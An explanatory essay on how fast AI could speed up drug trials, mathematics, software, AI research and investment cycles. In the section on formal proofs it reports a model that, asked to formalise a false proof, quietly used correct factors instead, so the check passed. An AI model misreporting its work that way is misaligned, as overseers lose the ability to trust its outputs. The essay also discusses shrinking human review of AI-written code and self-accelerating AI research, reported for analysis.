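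Trials can avoid waiting years for outcomes by measuring an earlier marker, known as a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage for cancer or lower cholesterol for heart disease. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists the approval in July 2026 of a pill that lowers LDL cholesterol. LDL cholesterol changes within weeks, whereas heart attacks take years to accumulate. Regulators trust this marker because many long trials had already measured both cholesterol and heart attacks. A new marker needs the same kind of long trials before regulators can rely on it.

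A marker is misleading when a drug improves it without helping the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. A trial that measured only heartbeats would have finished sooner, but its results would have supported using drugs that more than doubled the death rate.

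Even a good marker can fail for a particular drug. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol and raised HDL cholesterol, which was thought to be protective, yet its developer stopped a trial of about 15,000 people in 2006 because more were dying on the drug than without it. The drug also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol tests don't measure. More intelligence might help researchers notice such side effects earlier, but only if someone measures them.

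### The first COVID-19 vaccines

The development of the COVID-19 vaccines shows how far people could compress a trial programme without advanced AI. A new vaccine takes five to ten years on average (Humphreys and Eaton, 2021, *Accelerating vaccine trials*), and clinical trials take up most of that time. The fastest before 2020 was the mumps vaccine, which took about five years (*A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine*). Moderna's vaccine went from a finished design to emergency authorisation in 340 days. The first three dates in the table come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

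| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since design |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the genetic sequence of the virus | −2 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) finalise the vaccine's sequence | 0 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose in phase 1 | 63 |
| 29 May | Phase 2 begins | 137 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 196 |
| 22 October | Phase 3 finishes enrolling about 30,000 people | 283 |
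| 16 November | First results: 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group | 308 |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorisation | 322 |
| 18 December | FDA authorises the vaccine | 340 |

The design took two days, so a mind a thousand times faster could have saved at most two days on that step. It was quick because much of the research already existed. Scientists had studied the spike protein of related coronaviruses and learned how to hold it in a stable shape, and others had spent decades learning how to get messenger RNA safely into cells. *Preparing for COVID-19 exit strategies* gives two to five years for the exploratory stage of an ordinary vaccine and another two for tests in cells and animals. The 340 days leave out most of this earlier work, so they are a poor guide to how long a vaccine against an unfamiliar kind of germ would take.

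Much of the remaining saving came from overlapping the stages. Phase 2 began while researchers were still following the phase 1 volunteers, and phase 3 began before phase 2 had finished. Companies manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The American government's Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, paid for much of this, so a failed vaccine would have wasted a lot of money but added little delay. The regulator shortened its review to 18 days and granted an emergency authorisation, which requires less follow-up than full approval.

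High infection rates also helped. A vaccine trial needs a certain number of infections before it can tell the two groups apart:

waiting time = cases needed / (people at risk × monthly infection rate)

If a vaccine trial needs 150 cases among 20,000 unvaccinated people, reaching that number takes a month and a half when 0.5 per cent of them fall ill each month, and 15 months when 0.05 per cent do. The epidemic that made the vaccine urgent therefore also shortened its trial, because more people fell ill each month.

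Other waits would have been the same however many people caught the virus. The two doses were 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after the second, which adds up to about three months. In December 2020, it was still unknown how long protection would last and whether the vaccine had very rare side effects. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that mostly affected young men, came to light only in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccines.

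Amodei argues that the mRNA vaccines should have been approved in about two months instead of nine. Giving two doses and waiting two weeks for immunity to build up takes six weeks, which would leave less than three weeks to enrol people, wait for infections and check the results. Meeting that timeline therefore seems to require a different kind of trial, or a decision to offer the vaccine while the evidence was still coming in.

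### Ways to shorten a trial

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for infections to occur naturally, so a few dozen people can replace thousands. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely on evidence of this kind. For COVID-19, the method came too late to help with the first vaccines. Researchers in London couldn't infect any volunteers until March 2021, because they had to produce a suitable dose of the virus and win ethical approval first. They gave the virus to 36 healthy young adults, and about half became infected. Such a trial quickly shows whether a vaccine prevents infection in young people, but it reveals little about severe illness in older people and is too small to detect rare side effects. Challenge trials also don't help with slow diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's.

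Adaptive trials save time on recruiting patients and starting new studies. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments in hospitals under one protocol. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and within three months had shown that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. Its main measure was death within 28 days, so each patient's outcome still took four weeks to observe. Few trials can recruit thousands of patients so quickly, because few diseases put that many people in hospital at once.

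The FDA is trying to shorten the pause between trial phases. In April 2026 it announced two trials that send it safety signals and results as they occur, one by AstraZeneca in a type of lymphoma and one by Amgen in lung cancer. It had already received and checked signals from the AstraZeneca trial, which shows the data link works, but neither trial had yet shown that drugs reach patients sooner. In the hypothetical cancer programme, removing every pause for analysis and planning would save 15 of the 108 months.

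Simulation might replace whole experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues left this out of their estimates because they found it hard to predict, though they accept that it could reduce the time spent waiting on biological processes, which takes up most of their shortened project. So far, AI has shortened the stages before human testing much more than the trials. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a drug for lung fibrosis that went from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical work in 18 months, instead of the usual five or six years. In 2025 its developer, Insilico Medicine, published results from a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose in patients on the highest dose and fell in those on placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and lung capacity is only a marker for how long patients live.

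Simulations can also reduce the number of failed programmes by helping researchers choose better drugs to test, as in the F/p argument. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so the possible gain is large. To replace a trial, a simulation would have to predict outcomes that nobody has yet seen. Regulators could trust it only after comparing many of its predictions with results in real patients, which takes years for slow diseases.

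Regulatory review gives the clearest recent evidence of how much delay an institution can remove. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher scheme that aimed to cut drug reviews from 10–12 months to 1–2 months after the final submission. The agency reported that it made a decision on the lung cancer drug Hernexeos 44 days after its filing date (FDA, 2026). It says voucher drugs must meet the same safety and effectiveness standards as other drugs.

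The comparison makes the scheme look somewhat better than it is. Companies can submit parts of an application early, so reviewers do some of the reading before the 44 days begin. Hernexeos also had strong results, with tumours shrinking substantially in 76 per cent of previously untreated patients, against an expected 30 to 45 per cent. The scheme also gives a few chosen drugs extra attention from senior staff, which the FDA could hardly offer every applicant. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short of staff after the mass departures of 2025.

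Two former FDA officials disagree with the emphasis on speed. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *DIA* that Peter Stein, who once led the agency's Office of New Drugs, argued that one or two months is too short for a thorough review. Richard Pazdur, who briefly headed the agency's drug centre, said the aim should be efficiency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026). Neither objection is evidence that any fast decision was wrong, but it is too early to tell whether all the approvals were correct, because the harms a hurried reviewer might miss can take years to appear.

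The scheme may not last long enough to provide an answer. In November 2026, BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relayed a Reuters report that the agency had quietly shelved it after approving 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. An FDA spokesperson said work was continuing. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* says the drugs still waiting may return to the standard review time of 10 to 12 months. One of them, a form of psilocybin for depression, could not be sold even after approval until drug-enforcement officials and individual states reclassified it.

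### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei knows that trials are slow, and his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years rests mainly on faster discovery. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. If powerful AI made them ten times as often, most of the remaining progress would follow. Many of these discoveries are independent, as the previous section explained, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

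He gives reasons to think that intelligence is what limits the number of major discoveries. The same few researchers often make more than one, which suggests skill more than luck. Successful projects are often small and unfashionable, which suggests that money isn't the main constraint. And many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

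The CRISPR example is weaker than it seems, because researchers spent part of those 25 years finding out what the odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA were for. Experiments in 2007 showed that the sequences protect bacteria against viruses, and in 2011 another team identified an RNA molecule that the cutting system needs. The editing tool followed in 2012. A brilliant reader of the first reports could not have deduced all this, but might have proposed the right experiments much sooner. So some unknown part of the delay was thinking time, and the rest was laboratory work that depended on earlier results.

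The repeated success of a few researchers is also ambiguous evidence, because a first discovery brings money, equipment and talented students that make a second more likely. The experts Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted doubted that AI could generate hypotheses 100 times faster, but Amodei's argument requires only a tenfold speedup, and nobody asked them about that.

The delay between a discovery and its use is a larger difficulty. Amodei thinks a drug with a strong effect could go from start to finish in about a year. The COVID-19 vaccines came close, but they were tested against a fast-spreading disease, and outcomes appeared within weeks. The hypothetical cancer drug would still take five and a half years with fast minds. At that pace, only drugs that enter trials in the first four or five years of a decade would reach patients by its end. A decade could therefore produce a century's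 worth of discoveries in biology but much less than a century's worth of new treatments.

The problem is worst for ageing. Amodei suggests that human lifespan might double to 150 years, and recognises that ageing research needs a faster way to learn, perhaps through reliable biological markers. But nobody has followed a treated person to 150, so researchers would have to trust such a marker long before they could check it against actual lifespan. Short-lived animals could provide some of the evidence. A mouse lives for two or three years, so a decade allows only three or four full-lifespan experiments if each has to wait for the one before.

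## How far can mathematics, software and AI research be compressed?

A mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and a programmer can see whether a change works as soon as the computer has run it. Almost the whole cycle in these fields consists of thinking and writing, so Amdahl's law allows a very large speed-up. AI systems already do much of this work, so there is evidence about what slows the cycle once thinking becomes fast. In mathematics and software, the remaining delay comes mostly from people checking the results and deciding what to do with them. AI research is also limited by the computing time its experiments and training runs need.

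### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions and had been open for nearly 90 years. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said its model found the solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours, for a total of less than four and a half days.

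A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, again from an unreleased model. OpenAI says 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. The average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, uses in about three hours of thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

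The three hours cover only the successes. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced a result for roughly 9 per cent of them. If every failure also took three hours, OpenAI paid for about 32 hours of thinking per result (F/p, with F = 3 and p = 0.093). But the model could work on most of these problems at once, so the failures add to the cost without delaying the successes.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected the model had posed some of the problems itself. These were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can take over at least part of the work of choosing problems, although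 somebody still has to judge which answers are worth having.

### What a formal proof settles

Some of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and counted 300 formalised main results among the remaining 719, or about 42 per cent. If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps or added assumptions, the theorem as written in Lean is true. No referee has to follow the argument, which almost eliminates the slowest part of traditional checking for these results.

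Somebody still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people wanted to prove. A formal statement might define a term too narrowly or add a condition that makes the problem easy, and Lean would still accept its proof. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. How long the check takes depends on the statement. One of the most striking results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A specialist can read that quickly. A statement that relies on many new definitions takes longer to check, because each of them could be wrong.

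A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that the proof had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

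Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest formal version needs five, so it proves a weaker result. They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

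Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a task no program can always solve. The result applies to methods that must work for every possible text, so it doesn't prevent a person or an AI system from comparing one paper with its code line by line.

A formal check also does not establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. An AI system could search the literature for earlier proofs in minutes. Importance is harder to judge quickly, because it depends partly on what other people later do with the result.

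### How far outside review has come

The first errors emerged within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them. A company representative also said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

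Errors can spread because the manuscripts build on one another. One claims that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An AI system can produce such a chain in days, but a mistake near the start could invalidate the results that depend on it. Formal proofs matter most for the early results in a chain, since later ones can then rely on them without waiting for a referee.

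At the end of November, Infobae still listed three withdrawals, along with an unspecified number of corrected papers. This is only mildly reassuring, because the count leaves out errors that nobody has found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof, which are the majority.

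Poor writing slows the checking further. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Clearer writing would help, and OpenAI has promised it for future releases.

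If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the roughly 420 manuscripts without a formal proof, clearing the backlog would take about 16 person-years. The two weeks are a guess, and the longest papers would surely take longer. A hundred specialists could finish in about two months, but only if each knew the right subject and had nothing else to do. The manuscripts also compete with other new work for the same readers. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

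The Navier–Stokes solution had a head start of four weeks, but mathematicians were still trying to follow its reasoning when they met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October. By then 51 days had passed, nearly 12 times as long as the model took to find and formalise the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, said the problem had "apparently" been solved but the proof still needed to be examined. The institute's rules make that process long by design, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* explains.

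OpenAI tried to arrange in advance for its next three results to be checked. It announced them on 26 October, including an algorithm that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logical problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis joined the group examining the algorithm, but the group stressed that taking part did not certify the result. The day before the announcement, the independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study had advised companies against choosing who sees results first, warning that this could make access unequal and let companies borrow the reputations of the people they choose.

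Another of the October results is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI is keeping it private until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. The delay before anybody else can start checking the proof is therefore a choice, and the five physicists control how long it lasts.

How much the slow reading matters depends on what mathematics is for. If the aim is human understanding, nothing that happens in 88 hours can replace people's months of study. But a computer can use a theorem that nobody understands. Four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite the one on the zeta function. As long as each result has a correct formal statement and a formal proof, AI systems could build on one another's work at their own speed while people study it separately. New theorems would then not have to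 wait for people to understand earlier ones, though anyone who wanted to know why the theorems are true would still need time to study them.

### Software that people no longer read

The same problem appears in software companies, where developers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues review before accepting. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double the number of accepted pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

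The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Not all of this was due to AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that the tools raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, which is plausible, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

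Developers didn't simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew. The larger change was in who read the code.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
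| Share reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Total pull requests tripled, partly because the company had more people writing code. The number of reviewers rose only by half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The average time in review rose by roughly 12 per cent after a developer adopted AI.

The company mostly turned to automated review rather than keep its old standard of human review and accept a queue. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. The finding doesn't show that automated review works as well as a careful colleague, since some defects take years to surface and nobody measured how easy the code would be to maintain. If later evidence is equally good, much of human code review will prove replaceable. Open-source projects seem to be moving in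 the same direction. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without any explicit review.

The company is also close to a best case. It placed no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, and spending per developer on one tool rose about twentyfold in nine months. Adopting AI still increased output by only 12 per cent in code repositories created before 2022, a gain that may have been due to chance, compared with 44 per cent in newer ones. Older code often contains decisions that nobody wrote down, so both developers and AI tools may need to ask someone or experiment before they can change it safely.

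### From code to releases to users

A pull request doesn't affect users until somebody releases a new version. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, there was more than twice as much activity per release as before. Releases may have become larger, or much of the new code may never have reached users, but we can't tell which from these figures alone.

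There are good reasons for the three measures to diverge. A release combines many changes, and somebody has to decide that they belong together, test the combination and prepare users for it. Teams often release on a fixed schedule, so faster coding adds more to each version without making it come out sooner. Customers may also dislike frequent updates, because each one can break something they rely on. Use depends on other people hearing about a program and having a reason to switch to it, and writing programs faster does not proportionally increase the number of people who need them.

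Some projects avoid most of these delays. Porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to another programming language took just 11 days. A port is supposed to do what the original program did, so nobody has to decide what users want. Bun also had a large collection of automated tests, mostly written in JavaScript or a close relative of it. They check what the program does, whatever language it is written in, so the developers could run them on the new version and see at once where it failed.

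The old program therefore defined success for the port in advance, as a correct formal statement does for a proof. The check is less complete than it is for a proof, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a fault that appears once a year won't show up in 11 days. A new product has no old version to compare with, and its developers must find out whether people want it, which may take months even if writing the code takes an afternoon.

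### How much AI research is automated

AI research combines software with open-ended science, and the two leading companies measure its automation differently. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The definition assumes that people direct the system, and OpenAI says people still set its priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

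Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 per cent, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervise what Claude leads. Anthropic had also reported, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

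Neither measure shows how much sooner a new model arrives. In the software company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as containing AI-written code by the end of the study period, but their main estimate of the gain in output was 46 per cent. Similarly, an AI system might lead a quarter of a laboratory's work without cutting the time to a new model by a quarter, if that work would otherwise have run in parallel with slower work.

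An independent study found less favourable results for open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Given six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents completed all the engineering without human help. But the researchers who wrote the original papers judged that the agents had made no substantial progress on the research questions, and rejected both of the papers the agents produced.

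Two papers are a small sample, and an author may judge a different approach to the same question harshly. The result still fits OpenAI's definition quite well. Agents could do tasks that somebody had specified, but did poorly when they had to decide which experiments would answer a broad question. In terms of F/p, they greatly shortened each attempt but did little to improve the chance of success.

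People may also be reviewing the code behind AI research less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and finds traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period studied. This is a minimum, because much AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably account for it.

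### Training runs and experiments

Even if AI systems did all the thinking, developing a new model would still take time on computer chips. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model. Its staff spend 5 months planning, coding and analysing results, and wait 3 months for experiments, 3 for the final training run and 1 for tests before release. If the planning, coding and analysis went 100 times faster, the cycle would take 7.05 months, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. The numbers are invented, and real projects overlap these steps, but any company that already keeps its chips busy faces the same limit.

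If AI researchers propose ten times as many experiments but the company has no more chips, it can make each experiment a tenth of the size, leave most of them undone or let the queue grow. Small experiments are fast, but some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, so the company has to test the most promising methods at larger scale. Better judgement would help by ruling out experiments that were never going to be useful. In the invented example, halving the number of experiments would save another month and a half.

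Some experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones, and researchers can't correct a finished model's weaknesses until they find them. Splitting the calculation among more chips can shorten a single experiment, but only up to a point, because the chips must exchange results and each training step builds on the last.

More efficient algorithms can shorten experiments further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year on average. The full reduction would shorten a week of training to less than 15 minutes. But companies have mostly used such savings to train more capable models, as Gustafson's argument about larger computers would suggest. A company could instead choose shorter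 training runs and accept a smaller improvement in each model.

### When would AI research accelerate itself?

Better AI could help design better algorithms, which would in turn produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in other inputs, such as researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities would become infinite in finite time, and it doesn't require AI to do all the research.

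Their models use elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. If a 1 per cent increase in AI capabilities raises the rate of new algorithmic improvements by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. The basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find further improvements. In the second, better algorithms raise AI capabilities, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and acceleration sustains itself if the two loops together exceed 1:

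direct effect of algorithms on new improvements + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on new improvements) > 1

Suppose, again with invented elasticities, that the direct effect is 0.3 and the other two are 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.7. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, improvements arrive about 1.6 times as fast in absolute terms, but the level they add to is twice as high, so the percentage growth rate falls by about a fifth. If the effect of capabilities on new improvements were 1 instead of 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 7 per cent. Even complete automation need not produce an explosion, because the total can stay below 1 if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

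The elasticities can also change. Cunningham and colleagues extend the model to include human labour, data and several uses of computing power. If AI can do only part of the research, or if new ideas require many large experiments, the effect of capabilities on new improvements falls as the missing input becomes scarcer. Acceleration could then begin but later fade. An extension with economic feedback has the opposite effect, since revenue from better AI can pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones, because AI might become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy.

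The paper compares its model with current evidence by measuring capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. It calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with four at the threshold. The paper therefore judges that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

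The 9 per cent may be too high. It comes from reported gains in engineering, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did well at engineering but made little progress on the research itself. The figure could also be out of date if newer systems contribute more. Two of the researchers, who work at METR, call the calibration "very loose" in a note on its website and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Even if the correct figure is below 15 per cent, progress need not be slow, because companies can keep adding chips and researchers.

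The threshold also doesn't determine how fast an acceleration would be in calendar time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number like the reproduction number in epidemiology. If it is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Researchers can measure the length of the cycle separately. At a value of 1.2, the effect would be about 2.5 times as large after five cycles, which would take five years with 12-month cycles or just under three years with the 7.05-month cycle from the earlier example.

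## How far can business cycles be compressed?

Here a business cycle means the time a firm takes to decide on a project, pay for it, build it, sell the result and learn whether it worked. The phrase usually refers to booms and recessions. An AI company waits mainly for its own chips, but most firms wait for other firms, officials and builders, who work at their own pace.

### One investment, from proposal to revenue

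Suppose an American manufacturer wants a new factory to make pumps. The durations in the table are invented.

| Step | Months today | What it mostly waits for | Months with fast minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and proposal | 3 | The firm's own thinking | almost 0 |
| Budget round | 6 | The firm's own calendar | 1.5 |
| Contracts with builder and suppliers | 3 | Another party | 1.5 |
| Permits | 6 | Another party | 6 |
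| Construction and machinery | 24 | Materials and physical work | 22 |
| Hiring and training | 6, during construction | Another party | no extra time |
| Customer trial | 6 | Another party, and wear on the pumps | 6 |
| Total | 48 | | 37 |

AI shortens the analysis most, but it also shortens the wait for the budget round, though less directly. The firm decides on large investments once a year, so a proposal that arrives on a random date waits six months on average. Annual rounds let directors compare all the proposals competing for the same money, but each round takes the staff weeks to prepare. If AI does the preparation, the firm can hold a round every quarter, and the average wait falls to six weeks.

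The contracts still take half as long as before because the builder's managers and lawyers decide at human speed. The table assumes that the permit office works no faster than today and that better scheduling saves two months of construction. Hiring happens while the builders are at work, so speeding it up saves no time overall. The trial is no shorter because customers want to run the pumps for six months to see whether they wear out.

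The whole cycle is only 1.3 times faster. A firm launching a software service needs no permits or construction, so on the same assumptions its cycle would fall from 18 months to 9, most of it spent on the customer trial.

Revenue also arrives before the firm knows whether the investment was a good one. If customers sign one-year contracts, the firm cannot observe how many renew until the second year. If it wants to base its next investment on the renewal rate, it has to wait or guess.

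### Why factories took decades to gain from electricity

Some investments pay off only after a firm has changed how it works, which can take much longer than 48 months. The best-known example is electric power in American factories. David (1990) used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

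*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories were powered before these motors arrived. A steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in the room. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The change brought little benefit to many large factories, which in 1891 could still run their machines more cheaply on steam.

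The larger gains came later, when factory owners gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines placed in the order that materials passed through them. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest. But most of these benefits required a different building, so an owner couldn't get them by buying motors for an old mill.

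*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows how late the gains from electricity came. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's article, the growth of motor capacity accounts statistically for about half of the acceleration. Changes in the labour market also contributed. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, real hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, and employers hired more selectively and kept their workers longer.

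David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old plants that still worked. An owner who has already paid for a steam-powered mill compares its running cost with the full cost of a new one, including the building. Suppose running the old mill costs $100 per batch of cloth, while an electric mill would cost $80 to run plus $30 to repay construction. The owner keeps the old mill. If cheaper power cuts the $80 to $65, the new mill costs $95 in total, and it pays to replace the old one immediately. Electricity rates fell substantially in real terms around 1914–1917, and adoption sped up afterwards. The delay therefore depended on how much better the new plants were and how long the old ones would last.

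Redesigning the factories also took time. According to the online summary, engineers understood the potential by about 1900, but architects and electrical engineers had to work out the details site by site, and they could learn only as fast as firms commissioned new buildings.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from redesign and how much from the long life of old equipment. Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, built a model in which a firm can adopt new technology only by opening a new plant, and loses its expertise in the old methods when it does. The model produces a delay of several decades, similar to the real one. The delay almost disappears if new technology no longer requires a new plant, or if firms have no more expertise in the old methods than they later build up in the new ones.

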